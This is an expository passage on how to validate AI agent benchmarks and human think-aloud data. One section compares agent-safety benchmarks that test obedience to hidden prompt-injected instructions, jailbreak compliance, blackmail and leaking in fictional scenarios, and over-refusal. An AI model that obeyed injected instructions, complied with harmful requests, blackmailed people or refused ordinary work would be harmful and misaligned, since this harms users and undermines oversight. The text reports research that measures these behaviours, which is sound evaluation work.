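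Before building a task, a language model rated its intended difficulty on seven scales, including how much precision it requires and how easily an agent could confuse two similar items. After the page was built, a program replayed a recording of a person doing the task and measured 24 features, such as button size and the number of overlapping menus. It then combined these features into ratings on the same seven scales. Some of the features come from general information about the type of component, so the second set of ratings isn't purely a measurement of the page.

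The intended ratings predicted failure to some extent. Average pass rates fell from 87.3% on the easiest of four levels to 65.2% on the hardest. Precision was the best single predictor. Its rating had a correlation of 0.44 with the failure rate, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in failure rates between tasks unexplained.

How hard a task was for people was a poor guide to how hard it was for agents. For nine types of component, a person needed at most two steps, but agents' average pass rates were below 60%. Agents succeeded on only 38.3% of tasks that involved dragging the divider between two panels. In many failures with sliders, the agent found the right control but kept overshooting or undershooting the value.

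Guan and colleagues also gave models the same tasks through different interfaces. In the accessibility-tree version, the agent gets a screenshot and a text description of the page's elements, and it acts by giving an element's number. In the pixel version, it gets only the screenshot and must give the coordinates of each click. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with pixels. The harness was otherwise the same, so the 34.2-point difference came from the interface.

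That comparison changes both what the agent sees and how it acts. A third version helps separate these by putting numbered marks on the screenshot, with no text description, and letting the agent choose a mark by its number. GPT-5 mini scored 78.5% on this version. Removing the text lowered its score by less than 5 points, while removing the numbered marks lowered it by almost 30. Its main problem was probably pointing at the right place, although the marks may also have helped it see which parts of the page it could click.

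The result doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher with pixels (83.8%) than with the accessibility tree (81.5%), and it scored lowest with the numbered marks (77.0%). A low pixel score for GPT-5 mini is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't understand how a date picker works. The pixel interface is much less likely to explain GPT-5.4's failures.

### Controls that raise the difficulty

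Some designers build an adjustable source of difficulty into the benchmark. In Yang, Song and colleagues' *ACE-Bench* (2026), an agent completes a partly filled timetable or shopping plan. Each empty slot has 25 candidates. One is correct, and some are easy to reject because they break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit. The rest are decoys, which satisfy the slot's rules but break a rule for the whole plan, such as a limit on total cost.

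One control sets the number of empty slots and another sets the number of decoys. With no decoys, adding slots made agents take more steps. With 15 empty slots, adding decoys lowered the scores of all three models tested. This is evidence that decoys make the task harder, which they are intended to do by requiring agents to reason about the whole plan.

However, adding decoys also gives the agent more plausible options to try, because the number of candidates is fixed and each new decoy replaces a candidate that was easy to reject. The agent can check only a limited number of complete plans, so a lower score might mean that it is bad at reasoning about the whole plan or that it ran out of checks. A fairer experiment would vary the number of permitted checks separately from the number of decoys.

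*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests several sources of difficulty in a grid game. The agent sees only the cells around it and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. In the full game, observations contain errors, some cells stay hidden until the agent pays to reveal them, hazards spread, and the agent is sometimes moved to another part of the grid. To isolate each of these stressors, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka turned them all off and then varied one at a time.

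Some stressors made the game easier. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the environment moved it every ten steps but did worse when this happened less often. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think the moves helped it explore. GPT-5 mini showed roughly the opposite pattern, perhaps because the moves disrupted its plans. If these results are right, a designer can't assume that an added disturbance makes a task harder, or that it affects all models alike.

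Each point on the graphs comes from only five games. An agent that wins all five could have a true success rate as low as 48%, at the 95% confidence level. Many of the rises and falls could therefore be due to chance, even those with a plausible explanation.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also fitted a separate regression for each model, predicting wins from nine features of the game. This approach resembles the linear logistic test model but lets each feature's effect differ between models. The regressions predicted about 60% of results correctly, so these features left most of what decides a game unexplained.

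### When the setup changes along with the element

An experimenter who intends to change one element of a task may change several, as in the announced version of the stockroom. There, the agent receives a message that the code has changed, along with the new code, so it no longer has to notice the change or work out what the digits now mean. The 45 points are the combined effect of removing both steps.

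A vaguer message, such as "the labels have changed", would separate noticing the change from working out the new code. If agents passed 50% of the time with that message, noticing would account for 15 points (from 35% to 50%) and working out the code for 30 (from 50% to 80%). The message might also help by interrupting the agent and making it more careful. To check this, the researcher could send an irrelevant message after the tenth order. If interruption alone doesn't help, the pass rate should stay near 35%.

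In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), Zhu and Chang found that an accidental change of this kind had produced most of their original result. They had simulated a market in which a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate over a hotel room. Two rules protected the buyer. One stopped the seller from learning private information such as the buyer's budget, and the other stopped it from forcing optional extras into the basic package. In the first version of the experiment, the rules appeared to substantially increase welfare, measured as the combined gain to buyer and seller from the deal.

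But sellers under the rules also used a different offer format. They quoted a basic price with optional extras, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. Sellers without the rules had to offer a single package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Zhu and Chang repeated the experiment with one format and one method of choosing, using the same 30 simulated buyers. They tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model:

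| Model size (parameters) | Original effect of the rules | Effect with the same format | 95% interval for the new effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

For the smallest model, more than nine tenths of the apparent benefit disappeared. For the middle one, the benefit became a loss. Zhu and Chang don't conclude that the rules are useless, partly because these results come from one run per buyer and condition. They ran each condition three more times for the four buyers with the largest gains under the 14-billion-parameter model, and the average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some fall was likely because they had picked the most extreme results, but the size of the fall shows that a single run is weak evidence.

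They also checked whether the seller was really trying to make money, as the experiment assumed. A stronger instruction to pursue profit should have increased profit, but average profit was 33.8 under that instruction and 57.5 under the ordinary one. With only three buyers, this doesn't prove that the stronger instruction lowers profit, but it does mean that telling an agent to pursue profit is poor evidence that it does.

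Finally, Zhu and Chang replaced the model with simple programs whose behaviour they knew. The rules raised welfare by 18.7 when the program forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth, so the experiment could detect a benefit where one existed. The rules lowered welfare by 24.5 when the program simply maximised profit.

Benchmark developers could run similar controls before testing any model. In the stockroom, a program that never changes its reading of the labels should always pass the no-change version and fail the other two. A program that follows the message but never scans anything should pass the announced version and fail the unannounced one. If it passes both, the unannounced version doesn't require noticing the change, and if it fails both, the message doesn't give enough information to pass.

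### Elements that interact

The 45-point figure also depends on the rest of the task. Suppose all the stockroom runs so far had a tight time limit, and the researcher now removes it. Agents then pass 90% of the time with no change and 80% with an unannounced one. The change lowers the pass rate by only 10 points, compared with 50 under the time limit, because agents with time to scan their items usually notice the new code.

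Researchers call this an interaction, and they can measure it by testing all four combinations:

interaction = (score with both elements) − (score with only the first) − (score with only the second) + (score with neither)

The interaction here is 35 − 80 − 85 + 90 = −40 points. If the effects added up, the interaction would be zero and the version with both elements would have a pass rate of 75%. The same change would look like a minor difficulty to an experimenter who adds it to the easy version and like the main difficulty to one who removes it from the hard version.

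The grid game's ablations add one stressor at a time to an otherwise simple game, so they can't show which stressor causes the failures in the full game, where all of them operate together. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka would also have to remove one stressor at a time from the full game to find that out.

Interactions appear in several other studies. In the hotel market, each rule alone slightly reduced welfare with the largest model (by 3.5 and 8.4), but the two together increased it by 23.8. The interaction was therefore about 36, though Zhu and Chang caution that it appeared with only one of the three models. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* had to include three combinations of fractions with particular kinds of arithmetic in its list of elements, because separate values for fractions and for each kind of arithmetic didn't describe the difficulty well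 enough.

In ComponentBench, for example, GPT-5.4 passed 86.1% of tasks on uncluttered pages when it worked from screenshots alone and 81.6% when it also had the accessibility tree, a text description of the page. On moderately cluttered pages, it passed 72.6% with screenshots alone and 82.3% with the tree. The cluttered pages belong to different tasks, which may be harder in other ways too, but the model attempted the same tasks with both interfaces at each level of clutter. Clutter therefore makes tasks harder for this model when it has only screenshots, but has little effect when it also has the tree.

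Testing every combination soon requires many runs. Five elements, each present or absent, make 32 versions, and at 100 runs per version that is 3,200 runs per model. A developer who can't run that many can test the combinations most likely to matter and limit the claim to those conditions. For the stockroom, the claim would be that agents often miss an unannounced change when time is short but usually notice it when they have time to scan.

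## Do scores relate to other measures as the capacity would predict?

Changing one element of the stockroom task can show that the task is hard because of the unannounced change, but not that agents that do well in it also notice changes elsewhere, such as in a file format. To find that out, researchers give the same agents several tests and compare the scores. On the nomological account, the theory of the capacity predicts which correlations should be high and which low.

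Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different measures of the same capacity. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between measures of different capacities. Predictive evidence is a correlation between scores and some result outside the test, such as success on tasks the agent has not yet seen. Studies of AI models mostly use rank correlations, which compare how two tests rank the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

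### Two capacities, two methods

The standard way to examine convergent and discriminant evidence together comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method. A stockroom score depends on both noticing changed rules and skill at working in simulations. To separate the two, a researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods.

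In an invented example, forty agents take four tests, two of noticing a changed rule and two of planning a route. For each capacity, one test puts the agent in a simulated stockroom, and the other gives it the log of another agent's run and asks questions about it. The correlations are:

| | Noticing, simulation | Planning, simulation | Noticing, logs | Planning, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing, simulation | (0.85) | | | |
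| Planning, simulation | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Noticing, logs | **0.60** | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Planning, logs | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. The bold numbers compare two methods of measuring the same capacity. Campbell and Fiske's criteria apply to them as follows:

- They should be well above zero, which is the convergent evidence. Here they are 0.60 and 0.55.
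- They should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither capacity nor method (0.20 and 0.25).
- They should also exceed the correlations between different capacities measured by the same method (0.45 and 0.40).
- The capacities should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. Checking this takes at least three capacities, because two have only one correlation per method.

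If noticing and planning correlated 0.80 in the simulation, the convergent correlation would still be 0.60, but the simulation scores would mostly reflect something the two simulated tests share, such as skill at operating the stockroom. A developer who reported only the convergent correlation would miss this.

Real tests often fail these checks. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske also describe a test of "social intelligence" whose three parts correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.40 with dissimilar parts of a test of general mental alertness. There was therefore little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

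Measurement error lowers a test's raw correlations with every other measure, so an unreliable test can look distinct from others when it is only noisy. A simple correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the two noticing tests, this gives 0.60 / √(0.85 × 0.80), or about 0.73. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead try to correct for the error by measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations between the underlying variables, and formally testing whether the convergent ones are higher. Their demonstration uses data on 18,047 people, whereas studies of agents rarely have more than a few dozen models.

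### Four benchmarks of agent safety

A developer choosing a model for an agent may compare candidates on a single safety benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether the choice of benchmark matters. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads the record of an agent's run and decides whether the run was safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, which is too few to compare.

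#### A score that needs no judgment

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe, and its F1 score is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. On balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores only 0.5.

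The choice of score also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure general knowledge. F1 correlated 0.76 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and balanced accuracy correlated 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, correlated only 0.16. The claim that a safety benchmark "just measures capability" can therefore hold for only some of its scores.

#### What seven models seemed to show

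R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the 18 models with results on all three very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge, where it called nearly everything unsafe. It may be too cautious. It may also score well on AgentHarm because it is too weak to finish harmful tasks, as the benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, because each tests different behaviour. But a developer can't substitute one for another and expect the same ranking.

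Across 18 models, performance on AgentHarm was almost uncorrelated with specificity on R-Judge (+0.02), though the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models were left out. The first seven models had seemed to show a trade-off between the two, with a correlation of −0.64.

Such patterns easily arise by chance when only a few models are tested. If two benchmarks are unrelated, seven models will still give a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. With 18 models, this happens about 4% of the time. The study had too few models, and adding questions to the benchmarks would not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically.

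#### A strong correlation and an uncertain null

Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with results from other tests. To control for general knowledge, they ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that scores on MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) could predict, and correlated what was left.

The largest correlation, +0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which uses special wordings to get models to answer forbidden requests. Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures harmful compliance, but not that it measures safety in general. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios was only +0.13.

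Both tests also used OpenAI models as graders, which could have raised the correlation, but it fell only to +0.67 when the team replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini. The size of the correlation is much less certain than its direction. Resampling whole companies gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would have included zero.

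For discriminant evidence, the team used tau2-bench's customer-service tasks. A safety score that mostly measured skill at ordinary tasks should correlate with success on them. After the adjustment for knowledge, none of the three safety scores showed a statistically significant correlation:

| Safety score | Correlation with task success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.41 |
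| InjecAgent | +0.16 | −0.28 to 0.62 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | −0.79 to 0.23 |

These results do not establish that the safety scores are distinct from task skill. With about 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least 0.62. It would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about two times in three. Discriminant evidence requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out correlations that would matter. Narrowing it to within 0.2 of zero would take roughly 100 independent models.

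### If every score rises together

More generally, correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence because scores can rise together even when the benchmarks measure different capacities. AI models learn from much of the same text, and a larger, better-trained model tends to do better on almost everything. Test questions in the training data can also raise several scores at once. Across agents, stockroom scores might correlate 0.6 with scores on a test of changed file formats, but nearly as well with scores on history questions.

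*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles, across 4,395 models. A correlation of 0.6 between two noticing tests is therefore no evidence that they share anything specific to noticing.

Campbell and Fiske's method partly addresses this objection because it compares correlations with one another. Even if shared training raises every correlation in the matrix, the two noticing tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with the planning tests.

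Researchers can also estimate the correlation that remains after accounting for general ability. If *r* is the correlation between two tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with a measure of general ability, the partial correlation is:

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose the stockroom and file-format tests correlate 0.70 with each other, and each correlates 0.80 with general ability. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so they share little else. If the tests correlated 0.85 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.58. But if general ability is measured poorly, some of its effect remains in the partial correlation. And if noticing changed rules is part of what makes a model generally able, controlling for general ability also removes some of the construct.

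#### Separating size, capability and error

Kearns builds this kind of adjustment into a latent-variable model, a statistical model in which unobserved capabilities explain the scores. He argues that ordinary latent-variable models, which come from psychology, allow for measurement error but ignore the AI model's size. He also argues that one earlier approach from computer science relates capabilities to size but treats all variation in benchmark scores as if it came from capability, so a quirk in one benchmark's answer format can look like part of a capability.

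His "structured capabilities model" has two steps:

- capability = *w* × log(size) + a remainder
- score = the capabilities, each multiplied by a loading, + error

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and *w* is how strongly a capability grows with it. The remainder allows for differences in capability between models of the same size. A loading is how much a task depends on a capability. The error term covers whatever is specific to a task. Kearns also transforms the scores so that they can follow an S-shaped curve, because accuracy starts near the level of random guessing and can't exceed 100%.

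In an ordinary latent-variable model, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns regards this factor as mostly a stand-in for the language models' size, and makes the same criticism of a similar factor that Ilić and Gignac (2024) called "artificial general ability". In his own model, the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14%, and roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, common-sense or multi-step reasoning, and keeping track of changes over many steps.

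However, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the S-shaped curve without size, so his results don't show that adding size broke up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something else models have in common, such as training data or a real general ability, must account for much of the remaining correlation.

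Kearns also tested whether his capability estimates could predict scores on a task he had left out. The predictions had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the computer-science approach, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The model helps state what needs separating, but the evidence that it separates capabilities better than other approaches is still weak.

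It would also be hard to apply to agents. Kearns used multiple-choice results from open models, whose sizes are public. Companies usually keep the sizes of their leading closed models secret, and an agent's score also depends on its harness.

#### Evidence that is harder to get

If high correlations are easy to get, low and negative ones are more informative. On Wang and colleagues' original panel, general knowledge correlated +0.60 with success on tau2-bench but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so better models did not do better on everything. This example is shaky, though, because the negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the panel to 40 models.

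Shared training also means a panel contains fewer independent cases than models. Forty models from twelve companies may behave more like twelve cases than forty, which is why Wang and colleagues resampled whole companies. Experiments that change one element of a task largely avoid this problem because the same model attempts both versions.

### Predicting rank on unseen tasks

People who choose an agent mostly want to know how it will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) therefore propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between an agent's rank on the benchmark and its rank on tasks outside the benchmark. They rank configurations, each consisting of a model together with its harness and settings.

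They propose three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest holds back a random part of the benchmark. The second holds back a whole category, so agents ranked on cooling equipment, for example, are then tested on hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewrites the tasks without changing their meaning, by rewording requests, renaming machines or adding irrelevant details.

Configurations would then receive a combined score:

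PV = α × *M* − β × *S* − γ × *Q*

*M* is the average benchmark score, *S* is how much the configuration's rank varies across the three tests, and *Q* is the spread of its scores across tasks (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The weights α, β and γ have yet to be estimated from data. The penalty for spread needs more thought, because if tasks are scored pass or fail, *Q* is 1 for an agent that passes half of them but 0 for agents that pass 80% or 20%.

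The best evidence that leaderboards need something like this comes from a 149-team competition in which agents handled industrial maintenance. On the planning track, public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across the 20 teams compared. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The public planning scores took only eight values, so many teams were tied and their order meant little. Patel and colleagues also cite another study of agents, which found correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between pairs of benchmarks.

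Some leaderboards rank agents much more consistently. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.88 between rankings on public and held-out tasks. If there were no ties, about 94% of pairs of agents were in the same order in both rankings. But this is the easiest kind of test to pass, and Patel and colleagues consider passing it uninformative.

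Agreement between a benchmark and a sample of its own tasks is even weaker evidence. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 tasks per benchmark were enough to reproduce the full ranking with an average correlation of 0.93, at an estimated 82% lower cost. The paper notes that this shows the smaller sample preserves the ranking, not that the ranking is valid.

Performance on different tasks is harder to predict. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how agents that operate microscopes would do on new tasks, using each agent's language model and settings but no information about what the new task involved, such as whether it needed one tool or ten. The effects of the settings varied too much between tasks for one ranking to hold across them. The benchmark was still useful for checking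 whether a particular agent could do a particular job.

Patel and colleagues have not yet run the study that would test their proposal. Even a positive result would show only that scores on one set of simulated tasks predict scores on another. They have no data on whether the rankings predict results in real plants, such as how often human operators overrule the agent.

### Doing a task and understanding the environment

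Two measures from the same environment can also diverge. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces T2QBench, a set of 30 text-adventure worlds with rooms, locked doors, containers and keys. An agent carries out tasks, such as fetching a key from the canteen, and then takes a quiz about the world, with questions such as where an object is or which key fits a lock. If the agent never went anywhere that would have revealed the answer, the correct response is "non-answerable". A program can grade the quiz because the game software records every fact about the world and everything the agent did.

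As the worlds became larger, the model GLM-4.6 went from completing every task to failing many of them, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Qwen3-32B completed about half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 (34% against 69%) but got more of the quiz right (59% against 50%). Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment.

The comparison between those two models is weaker than it looks, because an agent that explores less can correctly answer "non-answerable" to more questions. Liu and colleagues found that models often earned points this way on questions about how rooms connect and which direction they lie in. Qwen3-32B had its largest leads on those questions, of 18 and 13 points. It led by less than 1 point on questions about where objects are, which agents had usually explored enough to answer. A fairer comparison would use only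 questions that both agents had explored enough to answer.

An agent can still succeed without understanding its environment, for example by fetching a key without learning the map. In the stockroom, asking what each digit now means might expose an agent that shipped the right items by checking both shelves every time. But that agent might work out the answer from its own log once asked.

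## How are people's unprompted judgments collected, and what do they show?

If a researcher asks a person what each digit on a stockroom label now means, the question itself may make them realise that the digits have swapped. Unprompted remarks avoid this problem. But people often say nothing unless encouraged to talk, and the more a researcher encourages them, the greater the risk of suggesting the answer.

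### Four ways to get a judgment

Suppose people take the stockroom test, and a researcher wants to know whether the unannounced change was the hard part for them. Four methods are available, from the least suggestive to the most:

| Method | What the researcher says | What participants can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered remarks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Think-aloud | "Keep saying what you are thinking." | The researcher wants to hear thoughts of any kind |
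| Open question afterwards | "What was the hardest part?" | Something was probably hard |
| Rating scale | "How hard was it to notice that the labels changed, from 1 to 5?" | The labels changed, and noticing this matters |

If a participant says unprompted that the labels have stopped making sense, nobody has suggested the idea to them. But many participants work in silence, which is hard to interpret because they may have found the change easy, struggled with it or never noticed it.

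Think-aloud asks participants to say what they are thinking, without naming a topic, and produces much more speech. Someone might say "that shelf is empty, strange" and, a minute later, "this new code is the tricky bit". The second remark is an unprompted judgment of difficulty, even though the participant was told to talk, because the instruction did not ask for an assessment of the task. If the researcher had told participants to mention anything difficult, the remark would be prompted.

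### Reports of thoughts and reports of causes

The main defence of think-aloud comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They don't assume that people can observe their own minds accurately. They treat speech as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like eye movements or response times. In their theory, people who think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to, which is in short-term memory at that moment. There are three levels:

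- At Level 1, people say something that is already in verbal form, such as a number they are repeating to themselves.
- At Level 2, they translate something else into words, such as a mental picture of where a shelf is.
- At Level 3, they do extra work. They pick out thoughts of a particular type, or work out something they were not attending to, such as the reason for an action.

Ericsson and Simon argue that talking changes how people think only if it requires information they would not otherwise attend to. They call this Level 3 verbalization, and one of their examples is a study in which drivers had to report every traffic hazard they saw. Asking participants to report every difficulty in a benchmark would have a similar effect. They would have to keep checking for difficulties, which might make them quicker to notice a changed rule.

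Even a good think-aloud record has gaps. People can't report the steps of a well-practised skill, and they may forget a thought within seconds if something else takes its place. They also tend to talk less, or stop talking, when a task demands a lot of them. This is a particular problem for studying difficulty, because people may say the least when the task is hardest.

Reports made afterwards have the same gaps and also depend on longer-term memory. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people said more, and revealed more about the steps of a decision, when they spoke while making it than when they spoke afterwards.

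*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against such reports. It argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one experiment it reviews, people agreed to repeat a task that involved painful electric shocks, some for a good reason and others for a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster and showed a weaker physical response to the shocks, as if they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain.

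In another experiment, people wrote essays arguing against their own opinions and then changed those opinions. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and showed no awareness of having changed their minds.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible. So people are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but an onlooker could often have given the same explanation. A stockroom participant who blames the label change may remember struggling with it, or may only be inferring that an unannounced change would be hard.

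Ericsson and Simon reply that the inaccurate reports come from asking people about things they never attended to, which forces them to guess. They point to a 1931 study by Norman Maier in which people received a hint while solving a puzzle. Those who experienced the solution as a single step didn't report the hint afterwards, but everyone who described several steps did. Critics who cite the study often overlook this second group.

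The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different kinds of report. A participant who says "I don't know what these labels mean" is expressing a current thought, which Ericsson and Simon's defence covers well. A participant who says "The label change was the hard part" is comparing parts of the task and identifying which one caused the trouble, which is closer to the causal explanations that Nisbett and Wilson distrust. The lack of a prompt removes the risk that a question suggested the answer, but it doesn't give people better access to causes.

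### Cues and questions

In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne drew attention to cues that reveal to participants what an experimenter expects to find, which he called demand characteristics. These cues can come from a study's title, its consent form or the order of its questions. Participants who want to be helpful may then act or answer as expected, often without realising it. One of Orne's checks was to describe an experiment to people who had not taken part and ask how they would behave. If they predict the result, the cues alone may explain it.

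*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) applies this idea to Nisbett and Wilson's data and concludes that they do not hold up once demand characteristics are considered. It also objects to their inference from the similarity between participants' and observers' answers. The similarity is ambiguous because participants may remember what observers correctly guess. If people who have only read about the stockroom also name the label change as the hard part, a participant's remark could still be a real memory, but the remark alone can't establish that.

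People answering an open question have to recall the relevant event themselves, whereas a closed question reminds them of it. The reminder helps those who have forgotten, but it also lets others agree to something they had never thought of.

Ericsson and Simon illustrate the second problem with an experimenter who asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people could say it without remembering anything about their solution. If they immediately describe particular subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remember those subgoals.

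Informal questions can miss thoughts that people had, as research on word lists shows. People who have learned to pair A with B, and B with C, then learn to pair A with C more quickly. In early studies, people's answers to informal questions afterwards gave no sign that they had used B as a link. In a later study, researchers showed participants each item again and asked what came to mind, and most reported using at least one link. But very specific questions can reveal to people what they should have noticed, as critics of research on unconscious learning pointed out.

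A stockroom researcher could therefore ask what was hard before asking about the labels, and report the two sets of answers separately. If 10 of 40 people mention the label change when asked the open question and 30 rate it as hard when asked about it directly, neither figure is the number who struggled, because the 10 may omit people who forgot and the 30 may include people who were only agreeing.

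### Does thinking aloud change the task?

If talking changes what people find hard, their remarks are poor evidence about a test taken silently. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether it does with the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a control group without that instruction. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

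Thinking aloud slowed people down. They took an average of 125.1 seconds per problem, compared with 117.7 in the control group. They also solved slightly fewer problems (49% against 53%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067).

The problems that took longest were largely the same in both groups, with a correlation of 0.95 in average time per problem. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.79. When Wurgaft and colleagues compared similarly small groups who had all thought aloud, the correlation was only 0.83, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is probably noise. The study found no evidence that talking changes which problems are hard.

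The result may not carry over to tasks in which people have to discover the rules, since players of the Game of 24 know the rules from the start. In the stockroom, people who say aloud what they expect to find on a shelf might notice sooner that they were wrong. To test this, a developer could run a silent group alongside the think-aloud group and compare how much the unannounced change lowers each group's pass rate.

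### When speech changes the explanation

Remarks are most useful when different ways of thinking would produce the same behaviour. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people who reasoned aloud before choosing between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote short programs that could account for the choices, once using the choices alone and once using the choices and the transcripts.

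With the transcripts, the best program was significantly better on average at fitting choices that the language model had not seen, and it was better for 59.7% of people. The best program also belonged to a different class for 69.4% of people. For many, it changed from a program that directly compares the values of the two gambles to one that first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

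The better fit is evidence that the transcripts contained information about how people chose. The 69.4% figure is harder to interpret because the search for programs involves chance. Running the search twice on the choices alone might also move some people to a different class. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the change came from what people said.

### What 64 people said while playing ARC-AGI-3

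*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) applied the think-aloud method to ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. Its dataset, from October 2026, contains 144 completed games by 64 paid participants, covers all 25 public games, and matches recordings of the players' speech to 136,876 moves.

The instructions told players that the goal of each game was unknown and that they should experiment, try to infer it and say everything that went through their minds. After about ten seconds of silence, a reminder to keep talking appeared, with no advice about the game. Nobody asked the players what was difficult. But the instructions also said that detailed explanations mattered more than speed. This may have pushed some players towards what Ericsson and Simon call Level 3 verbalization, in which people explain their thoughts rather than just report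 them.

#### How the team coded recognition

Coding means sorting remarks or actions into categories according to fixed rules. Two members of the team listed 354 mechanisms, which are the rules by which the games work. For example, clicking a green support removes it. Players need 320 of these mechanisms to complete the games. The team then added detectors to the games' code to record when each mechanism first took effect.

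GPT-5.6 Sol used the transcripts and moves to label when each player first recognised each mechanism. Players showed recognition by stating the rule correctly or by taking a purposeful action whose result ruled out other plausible explanations. Triggering a mechanism by accident or simply finishing a level did not count. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of these labels and found 97 correct.

Players showed evidence of recognizing a necessary mechanism in 1,425 of the 1,825 cases (78%) in which they reached a level that had one. Every player finished the game, so while they may have got past some of the other 400 by luck, they must have understood some without putting them into words. Not mentioning a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a player missed it.

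#### Errors and confusion

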